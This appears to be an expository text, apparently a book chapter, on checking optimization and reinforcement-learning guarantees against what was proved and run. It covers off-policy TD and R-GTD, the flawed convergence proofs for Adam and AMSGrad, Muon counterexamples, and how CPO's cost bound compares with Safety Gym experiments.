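The classic result, which Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1997, covers on-policy TD with linear features, meaning that each estimate is a weighted sum of the state's features. Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie (2025), in *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains*, restate its core condition. The matrix

A = Φᵀ(γQP − Q)Φ

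must be negative definite, which means that xᵀAx is below zero for every nonzero x. Here Φ is the table of features, γ the discount, P the transition probabilities under the evaluated policy, and Q a diagonal matrix that lists how often each state supplies data. With a single feature, A is just a number. In the two-state example it is 0.98 when only state 1 supplies data and −0.52 when both states do so equally.

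On-policy data always make A negative definite, provided that no feature is a weighted sum of the others. The weights then converge with probability one to a point where the projected Bellman error is zero. The step sizes must shrink, but slowly: their sum has to be infinite and the sum of their squares finite. (The usual statement also excludes chains that alternate strictly between states. The on-policy example is such a chain and converges anyway, which shows only that this assumption isn't necessary in every case.)

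Gradient TD does not require on-policy data. GTD2 converges with linear features even if another policy collects the data, as long as A is invertible. This includes the case A = 0.98, where plain TD diverges.

Overmars and colleagues keep plain TD and restrict the environment instead. Their theorem concerns reversible Markov chains, which in the long run make every transition as often as its reverse. For two connected states i and j, take the probability of moving from i to j divided by the probability of moving from j to i. Let c be the largest factor by which this ratio differs between the evaluated chain and the chain that supplies the data. TD then converges with probability one if

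γ < 2/(c + 1)

With c = 1 every discount below 1 is allowed. With c = 2 the discount must be below 0.67, and a discount of 0.99 requires c to be below about 1.02, so the two chains must be nearly alike. The off-policy two-state example doesn't contradict the theorem, because the chain that supplies the data has to visit every state.

One example is a random walk that steps right with probability 0.6 under the policy being evaluated and 0.5 under the policy that collects the data, and stays put when it hits an end. Here c is 1.5 and the limit on the discount is 0.8. A sharper result for walks of this kind raises the limit to 0.909. Overmars and colleagues also searched numerically for the largest discount that keeps A negative definite, and found it well above their limits. TD may therefore still converge when the discount is above the limit, but convergence is not guaranteed.

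These three guarantees are for linear features, whereas most current reinforcement learning uses neural networks. Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, give a condition for networks. They take the average TD update as a function of the network's parameters and form its Jacobian J, the matrix of its derivatives. TD meets their stability criterion if

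vᵀJv < 0 for every nonzero direction v

at almost all parameter values. They split the left-hand side into a part that can become positive because the data are off-policy and a part that can become positive because the network is nonlinear. In the two-state example the nonlinear part is zero, and the off-policy part is 0.99 × 2 × 1 − 1² = 0.98, so the criterion fails.

Under Gallici and colleagues' theorem, the expected squared distance between the parameters and a fixed point of TD tends to zero if the criterion holds. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, a bounded and convex set of allowed parameters, updates that vary smoothly, shrinking step sizes, and data that are either independent draws or come from a chain that mixes quickly. They note that even a fixed point can have the wrong values.

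To meet the criterion they use LayerNorm, an operation that rescales the outputs of a layer so that they have the same mean and spread for every input. A crude version of the idea is to give both states in the example the feature 1. The TD error becomes 0.99w − w = −0.01w, and each step multiplies w by 0.999 instead of 1.098. (This also forces the two estimates to be equal, which LayerNorm in a wide network does not.)

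The abstract of their paper names LayerNorm as an example of a regularisation technique that can make TD provably convergent, but the result in their list of contributions is for LayerNorm combined with an ℓ² penalty on large weights. That result doesn't cover LayerNorm without the penalty. The network they analyse also has bounded weights and activation functions with continuous second derivatives, which excludes the common ReLU function because it has a kink at zero.

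### Why plain TD stayed in use

Gradient TD converges in more cases than plain TD but hasn't replaced it. Overmars and colleagues explain that gradient TD needs a second set of parameters with a second step size, while plain TD takes little computation, is easy to implement and works well in many settings.

Experiments support this. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Induced Mirror-Prox Temporal-Difference Learning for Faster Off-Policy Prediction*, tuned plain TD, GTD2 and TDC on four off-policy tasks and then ran each 100 times with new seeds. Two of the tasks were designed to make TD fail. The better known is Baird's counterexample, from 1995. Its usual version has seven states, eight weights and no rewards, so setting all the weights to zero gives exactly the right predictions. One action leads to the seventh state and the other to one of the first six at random. The evaluated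 policy always takes the first action, but the policy that collects the data takes it only one time in seven. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies its updates by 7 after the first action and by 0 after the second.

The other two tasks, a random walk and the Boyan chain, are mildly off-policy, with correction factors between 0.8 and 1.2. The table gives the average error in the estimated values over the second half of each run.

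| Algorithm | Two-state counterexample | Baird's counterexample | Random walk | Boyan chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD | 33.7 | 28.8 | 0.034 | 0.168 |
| GTD2 | 0.048 | 1.89 | 0.112 | 0.400 |
| TDC | 0.069 | 2.13 | 0.103 | 0.930 |

Plain TD has by far the largest errors on the two counterexamples and the smallest on the other two tasks. The random walk has the step probabilities of the earlier example and a discount of 0.99, which is above both thresholds that Overmars and colleagues derive for such walks. On the Boyan chain, GTD2 had nearly caught up with TD by the last step, with an error of 0.173 against 0.168. Its disadvantage there was speed, which a theorem about limiting behaviour doesn't cover.

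When the data come from a policy close to the one being evaluated, using plain TD instead of a method with the guarantee loses little. The guarantee matters much more when the correction factors are 0 and 7.

Deep reinforcement learning algorithms usually keep the TD update and add devices such as a target network, an older copy of the network that supplies the targets. Gallici and colleagues' Q-learning algorithm, PQN, uses a normalised network and no target network. They report that it can converge on Baird's counterexample, where versions without regularisation fail.

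### What R-GTD adds

The guarantee for GTD2 requires the matrix A to have an inverse. In the two-state example with data from state 1 only, A equals 2γ − 1, which is zero at a discount of 0.5, so it has no inverse there. The TD error is then zero for every w, so plain TD and exact gradient descent both leave the weight at its starting value. Every weight solves the projected equation, even though the true value is 0.

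Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, remove this requirement by adding a second term to the objective:

(c/2) × (projected Bellman error)² + ½ × (estimated value)²

where both squares are averages over the data and c sets the balance between the two terms. (This c has nothing to do with the c for reversible chains.) In the example with γ = 0.5 the first term vanishes and the second is ½w². Exact gradient descent with step size 0.1 now multiplies w by 0.9 at each step, and the weight goes to zero. In general the added term gives the objective exactly one minimum, whether or not A has an inverse.

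The drawback is that R-GTD's solution is biased towards zero. If A is 0.98, as in the original example, and the reward is not zero, R-GTD with c = 1 converges to only 0.49 times the solution that GTD2 finds. With c = 100 the factor is 0.99. The statement therefore has to make clear whether the author has proved convergence to the GTD2 solution or only to a unique solution.

Where A has no inverse, GTD2 has infinitely many solutions, and R-GTD approaches one of them as c grows. Na and Lee identify it as the solution with the smallest weights. This holds in their worked example but not in general, because the added term penalises the estimated values. It therefore selects the solution with the smallest estimated values, which need not have the smallest weights. The convergence theorem doesn't depend on their claim about the weights.

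A complete statement of the theorem might read: "We estimate the value of a fixed policy in an environment with finitely many states and actions, using linear features, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. We assume independent samples, and step sizes with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. For any c > 0, the weights of R-GTD then converge with probability one to the unique minimum of its objective. We do not prove a convergence rate. The theorem does not cover neural networks, sequential samples from a single trajectory, or a policy that changes during learning."

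Na and Lee then compared R-GTD with GTD2, with a regularised method that Huizhen Yu proposed in 2017, and with TDRC, which Sina Ghiassian and colleagues proposed in 2020. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over runs, of the distance between the final weights and the best possible weights. It gives these for R-GTD with c = 1 and for the best of the other three methods on each task.

| Task | R-GTD | Best rival | Runs |
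|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's counterexample | 0.730 ± 0.453 | 0.740 ± 0.411 (Yu) | 30 |
| Random environment, A has an inverse | 0.114 ± 0.044 | 0.130 ± 0.030 (TDRC) | 30 |
| Random environment, A almost singular | 29.2 ± 4.1 | 85.5 ± 15.2 (Yu) | 30 |
| Frozen Lake, a small grid world | 0.800 ± 0.307 | 0.622 ± 0.086 (Yu) | 5 |

R-GTD leads Yu's method by 0.010 on Baird's counterexample, but the 95% interval extends from about 0.21 in favour of Yu's method to 0.23 in favour of R-GTD. If the true difference were 0.010, a researcher would need roughly 29,000 runs per algorithm for an 80% chance of detecting it.

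Other results in the paper make the lead look even less secure. With the two smaller values of c, R-GTD's errors were 0.836 and 0.965, both worse than Yu's result. In a separate sensitivity analysis of c, the error on Baird's counterexample with c = 1 was 1.12 ± 0.62. Na and Lee don't explain the difference from 0.730, which is almost 40 times the lead over Yu. The task may also favour R-GTD, because in the usual version the true values are all zero and the added term pulls the estimates towards zero.

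The results are consistent with the claim that R-GTD converges in more cases than GTD2, whose error on Baird's counterexample was 1.58 ± 0.94. But that claim depends on the theorem, and it would hold even if R-GTD had performed slightly worse than Yu's method. The claim is also specific to GTD2, since Yu's method can handle a matrix without an inverse too, although according to Na and Lee its guarantee then needs either a constraint on the weights or an extra condition on the solution.

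The usual version of Baird's counterexample falls outside the theorem. It has eight weights for seven states, so at least one feature is a weighted sum of the others, which the theorem excludes. Chen and colleagues point out that both the matrix A and the table of features fail the standard conditions there. R-GTD relaxes only the condition on A.

The task with the almost singular matrix matches the theorem better, and the lead of 56 there is about 20 standard errors. Na and Lee started those runs with a very large error in the direction that GTD2 can hardly correct, so the result supports a performance claim for starts of that kind. On Frozen Lake, Yu's method had the lower average error, but five runs are too few to show which method is better. An author could fairly write that R-GTD provably converges in cases that the GTD2 theorem excludes, and that on Baird's counterexample its error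 after 30 runs was indistinguishable from that of the best competing method.

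## Checking the proof and looking for counterexamples

With a complete statement of a guarantee, a reader knows what to check, but the proof may still be wrong. The best-known case is Adam, an optimizer used to train many large language models. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it in 2015 with a proof that it converges. Three years later, other researchers found an error in the proof and showed that the theorem itself is false.

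A reader can look for errors of this sort without redoing the whole proof:

1. List every assumption and mark where the proof uses it. A step that needs a condition missing from the list is a gap.
2. Put numbers into each lemma (an intermediate result) for the smallest case it covers, such as two steps of an algorithm with one parameter.
3. Search for a counterexample in one dimension, where the algorithm's path is easy to calculate.
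4. Write out "for every" and "there is" in the order in which they occur in the theorem.

### What Adam does and what the theorem claimed

At each step t, the algorithm picks a point xₜ from an allowed set and then learns the loss fₜ and its slope gₜ at that point. Its regret Rₙ after n steps is measured as it was for the gambler, but against the best single point in hindsight instead of the best adviser. In this setting "Adam converges" means that the average regret, Rₙ/n, tends to zero. For a single parameter, Adam's update is

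mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜ × mₜ / (√vₜ + ε)

If the new point falls outside the allowed set, the algorithm moves it to the nearest allowed point. Here m is a running average of the slopes and v a running average of their squares. The decay parameters β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old values fade, αₜ is the step size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The original version also corrects m and v for starting at zero, which makes no difference in the long run.)

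### Two steps are enough to break the proof

The proof has to limit a sum of terms of the form

(xₜ − x*)² × ( √vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁ )

where x* is the best fixed point. Kingma and Ba replaced the squared distance by its largest possible value. The brackets then cancel one another and leave only the last √v/α. But the replacement gives an upper limit only if no bracket is negative, since enlarging the factor in front of a negative number makes the product smaller.

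Reddi, Kale and Kumar identified this as the error in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019, first presented in 2018). With many parameters the bracket is a matrix, and Kingma and Ba had assumed it was positive semidefinite, the matrix version of "not negative".

A small case exposes the problem. Take β₂ = 0.1, αₜ = 1/√t, and slopes of 3 and then −1:

v₁ = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1

v₂ = 0.1 × 8.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.71

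bracket = √2 × √1.71 − √8.1 ≈ 1.85 − 2.85 = −1.00

Plain gradient descent never has this problem, because it has no v and its step sizes only shrink.

### From a faulty step to a false theorem

A theorem can be true even if its proof has a faulty step, so Reddi and colleagues needed a counterexample to refute this one. They found one on the interval from −1 to 1. Its losses are straight lines whose slopes repeat in the order C, −1, −1, with C above 2. The slopes in each cycle add up to a positive number, so the best fixed point is −1.

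For C = 3, the example uses β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, Adam divides the slope of 3 by 2.86 and moves 1.05 times the step size towards −1. It divides the next two slopes by 1.31 and 1.04, which moves it a total of 1.73 times the step size in the other direction. Adam ends up at +1, the worst point in the interval, with an average regret of about 0.67 per step. This happens because the large slope raises v at once and so shrinks its own step, but v has mostly decayed by the time the small slopes arrive.

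The slopes are bounded, the interval is bounded, and the parameters satisfy Kingma and Ba's conditions, so this case refutes their theorem. Reddi and colleagues extended it to every fixed pair of β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual choices of 0.9 and 0.999. In the extended version, one large slope C is followed by C − 1 slopes of −1, and C depends on the two parameters. Adam still fails when the slopes come in random order.

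### The repair needed a repair

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, a modified algorithm that divides by the square root of the largest v so far instead of the current v. In the two-step case, the largest v stays at 8.1, and the bracket becomes √2 × 2.85 − 2.85 ≈ 1.18. The bracket can't be negative at any later step, because the largest v never falls and the step size never rises.

Their proof for AMSGrad also had an error, as Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, pointed out. The theorem lets β₁ shrink during the run, so each step t has its own value β₁(t). Another sum in the proof contains

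[ (xₜ − x*)² − (xₜ₊₁ − x*)² ] / (1 − β₁(t))

multiplied by a positive weight. Reddi and colleagues replaced 1/(1 − β₁(t)) by its largest value, 1/(1 − β₁(1)). This is valid only if the square bracket isn't negative, but it is negative whenever a step leads away from x*.

Tran and Le calculated two steps to demonstrate this. With slopes of 1010 and then −10 and x* = −1, AMSGrad moves from 1 to 0.99684 and back up to 0.99706. The first bracket is about 0.0126 and the second about −0.0009. The replacement multiplies the second by 10 instead of roughly 1, which lowers a sum that should have gone up. (The value they print for the first bracket is about ten times too small, but the argument needs only the signs.)

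Both errors come from enlarging a factor without checking the sign of what it multiplies, a mistake worth looking for in any proof of an upper bound. Tran and Le also found the second error in Kingma and Ba's proof and in three other papers.

Reddi and colleagues published a corrected proof of AMSGrad's theorem twelve days after Tran and Le's paper appeared. The correction changed one coefficient in the regret bound from 1/(2(1 − β₁)) to 1/(1 − β₁)², which raises it from 5 to 100 when β₁ = 0.9. The main conclusion still holds, that the average regret tends to zero if β₁ shrinks quickly enough during the run.

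### A counterexample for every fixed setting

The 2018 result left open whether Adam might be safe when β₁ is at least √β₂. It also needed larger and larger slopes as the parameters approached 1, so one could object that real gradients have limits. Heilman and Mohanty address both points in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (preprint, July 2026). They prove that for every β₁ and β₂ from 0 up to but not including 1, and every ε, there is a small δ for which the repeating slopes 2 + δ, −1, −1 drive Adam to +1, with no slope larger than 3.

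Suppose that β₁ = 0, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 0 and δ = 0.01. In the long run v repeats three values. The value after the large slope is

v = (2.01² + β₂ + β₂²) / (1 + β₂ + β₂²) = 5.8926 / 2.8525 ≈ 2.0658

and the recursion for v gives the other two.

| Slope | v | Slope / √v |
|---|---|---|
| 2.01 | 2.0658 | 1.39848 |
| −1 | 2.0125 | −0.70491 |
| −1 | 1.9619 | −0.71395 |
| Sum | | −0.0204 |

Adam subtracts these steps, so in each cycle x moves towards +1 by 0.0204 times the step size. But the best point is −1, because the slopes add up to 0.01. The total loss over each three-step cycle is 0.01 at +1 and −0.01 at −1, a difference of 0.02. The average regret therefore tends to 0.02/3 ≈ 0.0067.

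Heilman and Mohanty's proof is short enough to match each assumption with its use:

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| β₁ and β₂ are below 1 | m and v settle into a cycle of three values |
| δ is small enough | The sum of the three normalised steps stays negative |
| Every slope has a size of at least 1 | v can't approach zero, so no step becomes arbitrarily large |
| The ratio of successive step sizes tends to 1 | The three steps in a cycle add up as if their step sizes were equal |
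| The step sizes have an infinite sum | The drift carries x to +1 from any starting point |
| The step sizes tend to zero | Movement within a cycle dies out, so x settles at +1 |

Every assumption has a use, and no step needs one that is missing.

Several other optimizers also fail on the same slopes. Muon, applied to a single number, uses only the sign of m. Without momentum, it takes one step towards −1 and two equal steps towards +1 in every cycle, however large the first slope is. For AdamW, Heilman and Mohanty shift the interval to −4 to −2, where weight decay, like the drift, pulls x away from the best point, −4. For Adam, they also prove a version in which each slope is drawn independently at random.

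### Which comes first, the settings or the problem?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, seem to prove the opposite. The two results look compatible once the quantifiers are written in order:

- Heilman and Mohanty: for every β₁ and β₂, there is a problem on which Adam fails.
- Zhang and colleagues: for every class of problems, there is a threshold such that Adam converges if β₂ is above it and β₁ < √β₂.

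In the example with slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, some β₂ works for each positive δ, but no single β₂ works for all of them. Adam fails when δ = 0.01 and β₂ = 0.95. Raising β₂ to 0.99 makes the sum of the normalised steps +0.0017, so Adam goes to −1, as it should. But if β₂ stays at 0.99 and δ falls to 0.001, the sum is −0.0046 and Adam fails again. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ close to 1, Adam fails when δ is below about 0.75 × (1 − β₂).

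This example only illustrates the order of choice. Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns smooth losses whose parameters aren't confined to an interval, and its conclusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Adam's gradients tend to zero only if the gradient on every batch is zero wherever the total gradient is zero. Otherwise Adam reaches a neighbourhood of a point where the total gradient is zero, and this neighbourhood shrinks as β₂ approaches 1.

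The threshold is also very strict. For data split into k batches, the theorem requires 1 − β₂ to be at most a constant divided by k⁵, so with 1,000 batches it must be at most that constant times 10⁻¹⁵. In practice, 1 − β₂ is usually between 0.001 and 0.05. Zhang and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient and don't claim it is tight, so Adam may well converge at lower values of β₂, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

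They also prove that Adam can diverge when β₂ is small. Heilman and Mohanty noticed a mistake in the functions used in that proof. With three batches and the suggested setting, one of the losses is 1.5x from −1 upwards and 0.75(x + 2)² − 4.5 below −1. At x = −1 the first formula gives −1.5 and the second gives −3.75, so the loss jumps, although the theorem requires it to be smooth. Different constants would remove the jump without changing any slope, and Adam uses only slopes. More seriously, Heilman and Mohanty think the proof covers fewer values of β₁ and β₂ than the theorem claims.

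### Are the counterexamples anything like real training?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the counterexamples in the 2018 theorem don't show that Adam fails in practice, because the problem in each is chosen after β₁ and β₂, whereas practitioners start with a problem and tune β₁ and β₂ for it. GPT-3 trained well with settings of 0.9 and 0.95, even though they lie in the region where the theorem says a counterexample exists. Zhang and colleagues also ran Adam with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two small image-recognition tasks. When β₂ was large, the error was low for almost every β₁. It was about 1.4 times as high in a region where both were small.

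A real loss would have to be balanced almost perfectly for Adam to fail as it does in Heilman and Mohanty's 2026 counterexample. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, their formulas imply that Adam fails only if the first slope is between 2 and about 2.0027. With β₂ = 0.999, the upper limit is about 2.00005, and the average regret is below 0.00004 per step.

Rare, large gradients are a more realistic danger. Reddi and colleagues ran Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99 on a repeating cycle of 101 steps, one with a slope of 1010 and the rest with −10. Adam went to the wrong end of the interval, while AMSGrad went to the correct end. They studied this because Adam and similar methods had failed in applications where a few batches gave large, informative gradients.

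Gradients are more erratic when batches are small, and a larger β₂ seems to help in that case. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on a 1.2-billion-parameter language model in which the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more. The counterexamples are therefore better read as a warning about the choice of β₂ than as a reason to give up Adam.

### A better theorem didn't make a more popular optimizer

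Adam is a decent optimizer even though its theorem was false, and it is still more widely used than AMSGrad, which has a better theorem. In Reddi and colleagues' own tests, AMSGrad did better than Adam on logistic regression and on a small image-recognition network. But Parshakova, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Does Not Converge on Convex Lipschitz Functions*, suggest that AMSGrad's theoretical advantage doesn't consistently lead to better results.

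They report a similar history for Muon. Their counterexample is a single fixed loss, while Heilman and Mohanty's losses change from step to step. It has two parameters:

f(x, y) = c|x + y| + |x − y|, with c between 0 and 1

The minimum is at x = y = 0. Here too, Muon without momentum uses only the signs of the slopes. Since c is below 1, the two slopes have opposite signs unless x = y. Each step therefore raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount, so x + y never changes. If Muon starts with x + y = 1, the loss can't fall below c.

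With momentum, the result needs more conditions. One version allows any momentum, but it covers only certain starting points and requires step sizes that are fixed in advance and never increase. Another covers almost every starting point but only momentum below 0.5, which is less than people normally use. In both versions c depends on the momentum, so the problem is again chosen after the settings.

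Parshakova and colleagues then repaired the algorithm with error feedback, which stores the part of the intended update that a step left out and adds it to the next one. They proved that the repaired method converges on convex losses with bounded slopes, but its validation loss was higher than that of the version of Muon it was built on, at 0.388 against 0.265 on an image task and 3.43 against 3.27 on a language task. They conclude that worst-case theory for this class of losses is the wrong tool for explaining why Muon works, and that the explanation probably involves smoothness. They report the best of 30 or 60 tuning trials per method and give no measure of the variation between seeds. They also tested only one repair on two tasks, so another convergent version of Muon might do better.

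## Checking that the theorem covers the algorithm that was run

A proof can be correct and still describe a different algorithm from the one in the experiments. Researchers often prove a theorem about an idealised version of their algorithm, which may need exact averages over every possible outcome, and then program an approximation of it. To find out whether the theorem covers the program, a reader can take three steps:

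1. Write the analysed algorithm and the implemented one side by side.
2. Mark every substitution. Common ones are an estimate in place of an exact quantity, an average in place of a maximum, and a practical step size in place of a "sufficiently small" one.
3. Find where the proof uses the replaced item. Decide whether the proof still works, works with an extra error term, or fails.

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, is a good practice case because the original paper describes in detail both the version the theorem covers and the version that was run.

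### The update that the theorem covers

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) trains a policy to earn reward while keeping a cost under a limit. For example, a simulated robot may earn reward for running in a wide circle and incur a cost of 1 for every step outside a safe zone. The constraint is J_C(π) ≤ d, where J_C(π) is the expected total cost of policy π, with later costs discounted, and d is the limit.

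Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) designed *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO) to keep every policy within the cost limit during training, because a real robot can do damage while it is still learning. Nobody knows a new policy's cost before trying it, so CPO predicts the cost from the old policy's experience. This prediction, called a surrogate, assumes that the new policy visits the same states as the old one and differs only in its actions there.

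Suppose a robot takes a shortcut on 10 percent of its trips and collides on 10 percent of those, which makes 0.01 collisions per trip. A new policy raises both rates to 50 percent, so the true figure becomes 0.25. The surrogate starts from 0.01 and adds 0.04 for the more frequent shortcuts and 0.04 for the higher collision rate, each calculated with the other rate held at its old value. The total is 0.09, which would satisfy a limit of 0.1. The surrogate omits the product of the two changes, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both changes were 0.05, the error would be 0.0025, so the surrogate is accurate for small changes in the policy.

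CPO's idealised update keeps the changes small with a trust region, a limit δ on how far the new policy may move from the old one. It chooses the policy π that maximises the surrogate reward, subject to

J_C(old policy) + mean of A_C / (1 − γ) ≤ d

mean KL divergence between π and the old policy ≤ δ

Here γ is the discount. A_C is the cost advantage, meaning how much more total cost an action leads to than the old policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy then satisfies

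J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state.

This theorem allows the new policy to exceed the limit. The paper also contains a stricter update, which adds a penalty to the surrogate cost for moving away from the old policy. If the first policy is safe and all the expectations are exact, every later policy under this update meets the limit. Achiam and colleagues did not use it in practice because its steps would be too small.

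They nevertheless write, in their comparison with earlier work, that their method "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", but only the stricter update has that guarantee. In the abstract, they more carefully promise "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", which fits the trust-region update if "near" allows violations as large as the bound permits.

### What the program does instead

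The program that produced the results differs from both idealised updates. The table compares it with the trust-region update.

| Analysed | Implemented | Does the cost bound survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy with the highest surrogate reward | The best step under a linear approximation of the reward | Yes. The proof needs the new policy to meet the two limits, but not to be the best one |
| Surrogate cost and KL divergence within their limits | Linear and quadratic approximations, then a line search that shortens the step until sampled estimates meet both limits | Only up to the sampling error |
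| Exact expected costs and advantages | Averages over sampled episodes, with neural networks that estimate values | Only with an extra error term |
| At least one policy meets both limits | If no step does, a recovery step that only tries to lower the cost | No. The bound doesn't apply to this step |
| The original cost | The original cost plus the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state | Yes. The new cost is never lower than the original, so a limit on one also limits the other |

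The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, whereas the robots have continuous ones. This difference is probably harmless, because the averages used in the proof have continuous counterparts.

Sampling error matters more. Suppose CPO estimates a policy's cost from 30 episodes, and single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 40. The standard error is 40/√30 ≈ 7.3, so a measured average of 25 is compatible with a true average from about 10 to 40. A theorem could allow for this by adding an error term to its bound, which would then hold with a stated probability. But a run of 10 million steps, with 30,000 steps per update, has about 333 updates. Even if the extended bound held with 99 percent probability at each update, it would fail about three times per run on average.

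Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that approximation errors can make CPO "take a bad step" and produce a policy that breaks the limit, so they added a recovery step. Because CPO needs this step, it cannot guarantee that every policy during training is safe.

A comparison of this kind only covers the design. The program may contain ordinary bugs as well, as errors in privacy software have shown.

### A bound too loose to exclude anything

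Even if the program matched the analysed update exactly, the theorem would give little assurance at practical settings. With the usual δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of ε is

√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400

The cost may therefore exceed the limit by up to 1,400 times the largest expected cost advantage. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which raises the factor to about 5,600.

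If each unsafe step costs 1, the total discounted cost at γ = 0.99 can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the cost of a robot that is unsafe at every step forever. A trust region of 0.01 lets the policy shift up to about 7 percentage points of probability between actions in an average state. If the shift in one state favours an action that leads to one extra unsafe step, ε is about 0.07 and the allowed excess, 1,400 × ε, is about 99. With a limit of 2.5, the theorem then guarantees a cost of at most 101.5. Even the robot that is always unsafe satisfies this bound, so it is correct but vacuous.

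Smaller steps would make the bound informative. In this example the allowed excess is about 9,900 × δ, so reducing it to 0.5 would take a δ of about 0.00005, 1/200 of the usual value. A shorter horizon helps too. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the same shift gives an allowed excess of 0.9, and the highest possible cost is 10.

The bound depends on the horizon through the factor (1 − γ)². As in the shortcut example, the surrogate omits the combined effect of two changes, one that brings the robot to a new place and one that makes it behave differently there. In a long task these changes can occur at any pair of steps, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the horizon. The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the omitted effects raise the cost.

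### What the Safety Gym experiments measured

Since the theorem excludes so little, the evidence that CPO keeps to a limit has to come from experiments. In those of Achiam and colleagues, CPO kept the cost close to the limit on simulated robots, while a simpler Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. A Lagrangian method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ after each update:

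new λ = max(0, λ + α × (measured cost − limit))

With a learning rate α of 0.01, a limit of 25 and a measured cost of 45, λ rises by 0.2. This method has a weaker theoretical guarantee than idealised CPO, because only the final policy is guaranteed to meet the limit, and only if training converges.

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei got the opposite result in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 tasks with constraints. In each task, one of three robots must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without entering danger zones or hitting obstacles. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step adds 1 to a total that was limited to 25 per episode. Ray and colleagues ran every algorithm with three seeds per task.

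The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the cost. "Violation" is the excess over the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
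| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

On a task where PPO incurs a cost of 100, it exceeds the limit of 25 by 75. A violation of 0.593 then corresponds to a cost of about 69, and a violation of 0.018 to about 26. On the four-legged robot, CPO's average violation was 1.065, slightly worse than PPO's.

The Lagrangian methods were safer but had much lower returns. On the four-legged robot, their returns were 0.054 and 0, so their low constraint costs there came from policies that hardly did the task. The comparison is more informative on the simplest robot, where TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.565 and a violation of 0.014, while CPO had a return of 1.005 and a violation of 0.353. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps to it, but someone who treats the limit as only a target might still prefer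 CPO.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and note that their result contradicts the 2017 paper, which Achiam also co-wrote. Approximation errors are a plausible cause, but the experiments don't isolate them. Ray and colleagues also left out the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state, which had served as a safety margin in most of the 2017 experiments. Because the theorem allows such large violations, even the exact trust-region update might have broken the limit. Comparing the exact update with the implemented algorithm, in an environment small enough to calculate every expectation, would show how much each cause contributes.

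The violations refute the sentence about constraint satisfaction throughout training if a reader takes it to describe the program. They are consistent with the theorem, because its bound allows them and it doesn't cover the program that produced them.

### CPO and its successors in 2025 and 2026

CPO remains a common baseline. *CSPO* (2026) proposes an algorithm of the same name and compares it with 11 others on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later version of Safety Gym. The cost limit was again 25, and each algorithm was run with five seeds. The table shows the average cost on seven of the tasks over the last 100 rounds of training, with 95% intervals. PPO-Lag is PPO-Lagrangian, and C-TRPO is a successor to CPO that reshapes the trust region so that it contains only safe policies.

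| Task | CPO | C-TRPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 18.0 ± 0.7 | 24.3 ± 1.7 |
| Humanoid | 18.3 ± 2.9 | 15.9 ± 0.8 | 25.5 ± 0.7 |
| Hopper | 28.1 ± 3.5 | 23.2 ± 1.6 | 22.6 ± 7.1 |
| CarButton | 33.3 ± 2.8 | 34.8 ± 1.4 | 25.8 ± 2.2 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 ± 0.6 | 28.3 ± 0.5 | 26.8 ± 2.0 |
| PointButton | 25.0 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.7 | 24.1 ± 4.7 |
| PointGoal | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 24.8 ± 0.2 | 22.0 ± 1.6 |

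CPO ended above the limit of 25 on four of the seven tasks, and on three of them the whole interval lies above 25. It met the limit comfortably on the first two tasks, where the cost penalises excessive speed, and had more trouble where the robot has to steer around obstacles. C-TRPO was clearly above the limit on three tasks, even though its idealised trust region contains no unsafe policy. PPO-Lag's average was slightly above the limit on three tasks, but all three intervals include 25.

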